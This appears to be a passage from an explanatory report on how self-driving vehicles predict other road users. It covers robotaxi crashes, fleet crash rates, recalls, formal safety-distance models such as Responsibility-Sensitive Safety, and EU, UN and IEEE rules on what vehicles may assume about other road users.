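Some prediction failures had nothing to do with courtesy or rules. In March 2023, a city bus with a flexible joint in the middle pulled out in front of a Cruise car. The bus was slowing down, but its rear section hid the front one, and the software predicted that the front would keep moving and pull the rear along. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car began to brake too late. It ran into the bus at about 10 mph. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* described the bus's behaviour as "reasonable and predictable".

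In Phoenix that December, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's movement and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed and caused no injuries, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). When software doesn't account for a rare movement, all the cars running it are likely to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers may each judge the movement differently.

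### Speeding drivers and stopped robotaxis

In several crashes in 2026, drivers at high speed hit robotaxis that had little chance of escaping. On 16 November, two Waymos were waiting at an intersection in Phoenix when an oncoming SUV hit one of them. The impact pushed that car into the second Waymo, in the next lane, and into the vehicle behind, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported that one person had life-threatening injuries. Police suspected that speed was a factor.

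In June, an SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, crossed two lanes at high speed and rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red light. The SUV hit the Waymo's rear right, according to the federal crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

A perfect forecast might not have prevented either crash. A stopped car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared takes about 1.8 seconds to move one car length, so it would have to start while an SUV approaching at 60 mph was still 47 metres away. At that distance, the SUV's driver could still stop in time, but only by braking as hard as possible. The robotaxi would therefore have to leave before it was certain that the driver wouldn't brake, and drive through a red light into whatever space was free. In Phoenix, it had a car behind it and another beside it.

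In September, an SUV in Los Angeles sped into an intersection, crossed three lanes and drove against the traffic towards a moving Waymo. The Waymo began slowing to yield, but the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it backwards into a streetlight, according to the federal report reproduced by The Machine Record. An earlier forecast might have given the Waymo time to steer away, but the report does not record how long the SUV was visible or whether there was room to avoid it.

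### Fleet crash rates

Individual crashes give no sense of frequency, so the next source is the record of whole fleets. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault. For crashes with any reported injury, the results by type include:

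| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Between vehicles, sideways contact | 68 | 12 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |

Wrongly expecting other road users to yield would mostly lead to crashes at intersections and to sideways contact, for instance during lane changes. Even if this error had caused all 27 injury crashes in those two categories, the rate would be only one per 10 million miles, provided the crash reports are complete. This should temper the critics' warnings, at least for Waymo's current cars on the streets where they operate.

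The smallest improvement in the table is in front-to-rear crashes, which often depend on the driver behind. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) show this more clearly in *Rise of the machines*, a separate study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the federal narratives of self-driving crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. Its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, but other drivers ran into them from behind only 40% less often.

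These comparisons have limits. The police never hear about many crashes between human drivers, and Waymo corrects for this only in its figures for any reported injury. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so better forecasts could still prevent many crashes even in cars that beat that average. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage and no national rule requires them to. Raw crash counts from before and after June 2025 are also hard to compare, because federal reporting thresholds changed that month.

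### More assertive robotaxis

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He argued that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. The disruption he describes is a commercial version of the freezing robot problem.

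One pedestrian described a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) lists other behaviour that observers noticed, including illegal U-turns and rolling through stop signs. Accelerating behind a pedestrian saves a second or two, but it relies on a forecast that the person will keep walking. Cruise's robotaxi relied on a similar forecast in October 2023 about a woman who did not finish crossing the road.

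Waymo's published figures show no sign that serious crashes became more frequent as its fleet grew. In an example on its safety page, Waymo counts 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The totals through June 2026 imply about 80 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the 200 million miles added since the example had about 46, or 0.23 per million. But Waymo also changed its software many times and expanded into other areas over that period, so assertive driving could have raised the risk while other improvements lowered it by more. Comparing assertive and cautious versions of the same software on the same streets would isolate the effect of assertive driving.

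### What recalls and averages leave out

Recalls might seem a better way to count prediction failures, because manufacturers describe what went wrong. The five recall reports on prediction errors described above differ widely in how many collisions lay behind them:

| Recall report | Mispredicted road user | Vehicles recalled | Related collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2022 | Speeding car in a turning lane | 80 | 1 |
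| Cruise, 2023 | Bus with a flexible joint | 300 | 1 |
| Waymo, 2024 | Pickup towed at an angle | 444 | 2 |
| Cruise, 2024 | Vehicles and cyclists close behind | 1,194 | Up to 8 |
| Zoox, 2025 | Car creeping out of a driveway | 270 | 1 |

The number of vehicles recalled shows how many ran the software, not how often it failed. None of the five recalls concerns software that wrongly expected others to yield, although the Google crash shows that this error happens. Companies also file recalls for different reasons. Cruise called its report on the bus crash voluntary and, in explaining that decision, said it expected voluntary recalls to become commonplace. It filed the 2024 report because the regulator had asked it to, although it disagreed with the regulator's conclusion.

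The October 2023 crash also led to a recall, but Cruise's remedy dealt with what the car did after the impact. The company said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was instead of dragging the woman. A count of recalls for prediction errors would therefore miss this crash, even though two predicted paths crossed and the software did not act on it.

When a company does give a crash rate, it may use the wrong denominator. Cruise counted one crash like the one in June 2022 in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 5 million. More importantly, very few of those turns can have involved a speeding driver in the wrong lane. If, for example, 12 did, the software failed in 1 of 12 relevant encounters, which would be far more worrying than 1 in 123,560.

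Fleet averages have a similar problem, because a crash requires several things to go wrong. Let $n$ be the number of encounters per million miles in which the car relies on someone yielding, $f$ the share in which that person doesn't yield, $m$ the share of those failures that the forecast misses, and $u$ the share of missed failures that end in a crash. If the car avoids a crash whenever the forecast includes the failure, the crash rate is

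$$r=n\,f\,m\,u .$$

Two hypothetical fleets can have the same crash rate with very different predictors:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per million miles ($n$) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other driver doesn't yield ($f$) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Forecast misses it ($m$) | 90% | 10% |
| Missed failure ends in a crash ($u$) | 2% | 18% |
| Crashes per million miles ($r$) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Fleet A's predictor misses nearly every driver who fails to yield, but either its car or the other driver usually brakes in time. If Fleet A moved to faster roads, where there is less time to recover, its crash rate could rise sharply in a way that its past average would not indicate.

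Near misses can reveal forecasting errors that crash counts leave out. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated Cruise, it analysed 1,113 company reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which only five involved a collision. A count of pedestrian crashes would exclude the other 1,108, though some may have involved forecasts that were just as wrong.

To measure how often the assumption fails, researchers would need a record of every encounter in which the software predicted that someone would yield, including the probability it gave and what the person did. If drivers failed to yield in 2% of the encounters where the software had put the chance of that at 0.5%, its predictions would overestimate how often drivers yield, whether or not anyone crashed. Waymo's downloadable data cover miles, crashes and human benchmarks, but not the software's predictions.

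## Safety rules that limit what a vehicle may assume

Developers can assume limits on what other road users might do, such as how hard a driver might brake, instead of forecasting what those road users will probably do. The ego vehicle must then stay safe whatever happens within those limits. It must therefore account for a driver who fails to yield, even if the training recordings contained no such driver. The protection ends when someone exceeds a limit, so the remaining risk depends on where developers set the limits.

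### Keeping a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed such limits in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* and called them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argue that mileage alone can't show that a car is safe enough. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate they cite. They estimate that testing it would take about 30 billion miles, and they would restart the count after every change to the planning software. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that total.

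The simplest RSS rule concerns following another car. The car in front may suddenly brake at up to $b_f$. The car behind takes a time $\rho$ to respond, may be accelerating at up to $a$ until then, and afterwards brakes at $b_r$ or harder. If the rear and front cars start at speeds $v_r$ and $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

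The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its half-second response time, then brakes at 4. It needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres to stop. If the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres. If the front car brakes at no more than 4, it needs 50 metres, and a gap of 15.4 metres is enough. The last column of the table gives the traffic that one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

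| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Minimum gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 3,530 |
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| No limit (it could stop instantly) | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

If the ego vehicle keeps a gap of 15.4 metres and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² after all, they collide about 2.2 seconds later, with a speed difference of nearly 12 m/s. This collision depends on the formula's other pessimistic assumptions, because a follower that holds its speed for half a second and then also brakes at 8 m/s² needs a gap of only 10 metres to avoid hitting the car in front.

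Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the rule never hits the car in front, as long as the rear car starts at a safe distance and the front car stays within the assumed braking limit and doesn't reverse. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must begin braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The minimum gap is long enough for this braking to prevent a crash, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for movement along a lane. Neither proof shows how hard real drivers brake.

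The rule also avoids the enormous number of combinations involved in joint prediction, because the ego vehicle calculates a limit on its own acceleration for each nearby car separately and then obeys the strictest limit.

Other RSS rules cover cutting in, limited visibility and right of way. A car may join a road with priority traffic as long as the approaching driver can stop in time, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider crucial in dense traffic. RSS therefore also relies on some cooperation, because the approaching driver has to notice the merging car and brake at a certain minimum rate, and a driver looking at a phone may not do so.

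### Every position a road user could reach

Set-based prediction applies limits to every position an agent could occupy. For a car that starts at position $x_0$ with speed $v$, and can brake at up to $b$ and accelerate at up to $a$, the reachable stretch of lane after time $t$ is

$$\left[\,x_0+vt-\tfrac12 bt^2,\;\;x_0+vt+\tfrac12 at^2\,\right],$$

until the point where full braking would have stopped it. At 20 metres per second, with braking of up to 8 metres per second squared and acceleration of up to 2, the car will be 16 to 21 metres further on after one second, 24 to 44 after two, and 25 to 69 after three. A full calculation adds sideways movement and the car's size. The ego vehicle's plan is safe if it never enters a place that another road user could occupy at the same moment.

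This method uses no probabilities. A driver who keeps going in 5 merges out of 1,000 restricts the plan as much as one who keeps going every time, so a collision penalty or a short list of trajectories can't remove that driver from consideration. But after three seconds the set covers 44 metres of lane, and with several cars nearby there may be no free space left, which is the freezing robot problem again.

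One remedy is to shrink the sets. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) reports that Althoff and colleagues do this by excluding behaviour that would make the other road user solely responsible for a crash. This leaves the vehicle much more road to use, but if running a red light counts as such behaviour, the sets no longer cover a driver who does it.

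Another remedy is to apply the limits only to the immediate future. A review by Naumann and colleagues describes guarantees that a vehicle won't cause a collision in the next one or two seconds. *Behavior Identification and Prediction for a Probabilistic Risk Framework* (Gill, Pisu and colleagues, 2019) notes that a system can ignore interaction between drivers for only about that long, because people need roughly that time to respond. A vehicle can plan further ahead with an ordinary forecast, provided it can always stop safely if the forecast is wrong.

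### Trusting drivers who behave as expected

Naumann and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their planner looks for movements that suit everyone and assumes that the other drivers will play their part. If $p$ is the probability that they will, the expected cost is

$$p\,G_{\text{cooperative}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{fallback}},$$

where the fallback is a cautious plan, such as staying out of the place where the paths cross.

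The planner starts $p$, the probability that the other driver will comply, at 50% and updates it every second. Each second that the other driver behaves as expected, the planner halves the probability of non-compliance, so $p$ rises to 75%, 87.5%, 93.8% and then 96.9%. If the cost of the joint plan rises by more than half, the planner halves $p$ instead. Once further delay would force the fallback to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, the planner continues with the cooperative plan only if $p$ is above 95%. The other driver must therefore have complied for four seconds in a row. A single violation lowers $p$ from 96.9% to 48.4%, and it then takes another four seconds of compliance to get back above 95%.

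A separate check based on RSS runs 100 times a second and triggers an emergency response, usually full braking, if a safety margin is violated. Naumann and colleagues tested the planner in simulation. Where a road narrowed, two cars that each predicted that the other would keep a constant speed both stopped and stayed there, while two cars with the new planner passed without trouble. When the other driver ignored the ego vehicle, the planner detected this and gave way early. In a test at an intersection, they gave the planner a false forecast that an oncoming car had a 99% chance of turning right. The oncoming car went straight, and the ego vehicle braked late.

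The probability behind the 95% threshold comes from a halving rule that nobody has compared with real drivers, so the threshold is not a measured level of safety. Four seconds of ordinary driving are also weak evidence about a driver who is about to look down at a phone. In that case safety depends on the RSS check, which covers only physically possible and lawful movements.

### When drivers may rely on others

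German and Austrian traffic law has a similar rule for human drivers, the "principle of trust", under which they may rely on others to obey the rules unless there are signs that they won't. Austria's road traffic act makes exceptions, including for children and people who are visibly unable to recognise the dangers of traffic. RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care when an action could harm others. What counts as reasonable changes with social norms and court decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving would be impossible if a driver had to prepare for the worst that everyone else could do.

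The principle of trust is more lenient than Naumann and colleagues' planner, because a driver may rely on others from the start and must stop relying on them only when there is a warning, such as an approaching car that is clearly speeding. Neither approach helps with a driver whose earlier movement looks normal, which is also the case predictors are most likely to omit. The law mainly determines who was at fault. A driver may be entitled to rely on someone who has a 1% chance of not braking, but a planner given that probability might still do better to wait.

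### Who sets the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. Standards and laws have only partly followed this idea.

The engineering association IEEE (2022) publishes a standard, IEEE 2846, with a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider when they build safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that these assumptions concern physical movement and cover the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in common driving scenarios. They are meant to make vehicles safer without restricting them unnecessarily. IEEE also lists a 2025 amendment to the standard and a 2024 companion guide on applying the assumptions. The guide's scope includes ways to find suitable values and to update the assumptions as a situation develops,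 but IEEE warns that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

The EU has put numbers into law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in predefined areas, on fixed routes or as self-parking cars. Its original text includes these requirements:

| Situation | What the vehicle must allow for |
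|---|---|
| The car in front brakes | Braking as hard as that car can, unless another vehicle has just cut in |
| A vehicle cuts in, 60 km/h slower | The vehicle must avoid a crash if it would otherwise happen 1.64 seconds or more later |
| A pedestrian crosses in plain view | Crossing speeds up to 5 km/h, with the automated vehicle at up to 60 km/h |
| A cyclist crosses in plain view | Crossing speeds up to 15 km/h, with the automated vehicle at up to 60 km/h |
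| The vehicle turns into or across priority traffic | Others take 1.5 seconds to react and brake at no more than 3 m/s² |

The rule for the car in front is strict, like the lower rows of the earlier table. The limit for cutting in comes from the automated vehicle's own braking. The published values match

$$\text{time to collision}=\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2},$$

with a speed difference $v_{\text{rel}}$ of 16.7 metres per second, braking $\beta$ of 6 metres per second squared, a delay $\rho$ of 0.1 seconds and a further $\tau$ of 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. If a driver cuts in later than this, or was visible for less than 0.72 seconds beforehand, the regulation doesn't require the vehicle to avoid the crash.

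The last row of the table contains an assumption that others will yield. Priority traffic should not normally have to slow down, but the regulation sets a minimum time to collision in case it does. A car approaching a crossing at 15 metres per second covers 22.5 metres while its driver reacts and 37.5 while braking, so it needs 60 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in four seconds at its original speed. The other driver doesn't have to do anything if the ego vehicle has crossed by then, but has to brake if a pedestrian makes the ego vehicle stop halfway. A driver who only looks up after three seconds has 15 metres left and must brake at 7.5 metres per second squared to stop in time, even if they react instantly.

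The regulation states this expectation as two numbers that outsiders can check against real driving, whereas a predictor can learn it from recordings without anyone writing it down. Manufacturers may use other values if they justify them and support them with data from vehicles in service. The regulation also requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, but ETSC, a European road-safety group, objected that the draft provided no way to verify it. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that this removed the cap on the number of self-parking cars. For other uses, Europalov describes a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

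The United Nations has taken a less numerical approach. A UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The first regulation was not yet in force in early December. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

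According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts require a self-driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft technical regulation as requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Manufacturers instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They would therefore choose and defend their own assumption about how hard the car in front might brake. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also leaves them to explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and does not presume that any one method is better. ETSC,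 commenting on the EU draft, argued that regulators should set acceptable levels of safety themselves.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets almost the same standard, that of "careful and competent human drivers". According to Sidley, the United States had no comparable federal regulation in March 2026 and would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced that February, would expand the federal regulator's authority over self-driving vehicles.

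### Strict limits, loose limits and blame

An ego vehicle joining a lane where every car travels at 20 metres per second needs 40.4 metres to the car in front, under the strict assumption that cars may brake at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind needs more room because people react more slowly. With the EU's reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the other values unchanged, the formula gives 73.4 metres. Adding 5 metres for the ego vehicle itself, the space between the two cars must be about 119 metres. If cars are assumed to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, about 69 metres is enough. If gaps in the lane average 60 metres and follow an exponential distribution, a common model of random arrivals, 14% are long enough under the strict limit and 32% under the loose one. If every gap were exactly 40 metres, the ego vehicle could not enter under either limit.

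Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the strictest reading of "careful", which would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because that rule would block traffic. The UK made a similar point in April 2026 when it proposed a change to the UN guidance on disrupting traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the new wording would make clear that a self-driving vehicle may use an on-ramp even though other drivers have to adapt their speed.

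Loosening the limits brings back some of the risk they were meant to remove. A braking limit of 4 metres per second squared may be acceptable if drivers almost never brake harder, but not if one hard stop in ten exceeds it. Developers have to measure how often drivers brake harder than the limit, because formal proof can't determine it, and they face the same shortage of recorded emergencies as those who train predictors.

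Even a well-chosen limit guarantees only that the ego vehicle won't cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which can't avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it. The Waymo waiting in Phoenix when a speeding SUV hit it would have complied with RSS. Assumed limits on how people walk also don't cover someone whom another car throws into the lane, as happened to the pedestrian hit by a Cruise robotaxi.

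Under RSS, if another driver fails to respond properly, the ego vehicle must take evasive action, provided that it can do so without endangering anyone else. To plan that action, RSS uses a very simple forecast in which the other car keeps its current acceleration or, if it is braking, slows to a stop. This is adequate for a car drifting steadily across a lane line, but the ego vehicle needs a better predictor, trained on how people drive in emergencies, for a driver who notices the danger and swerves.
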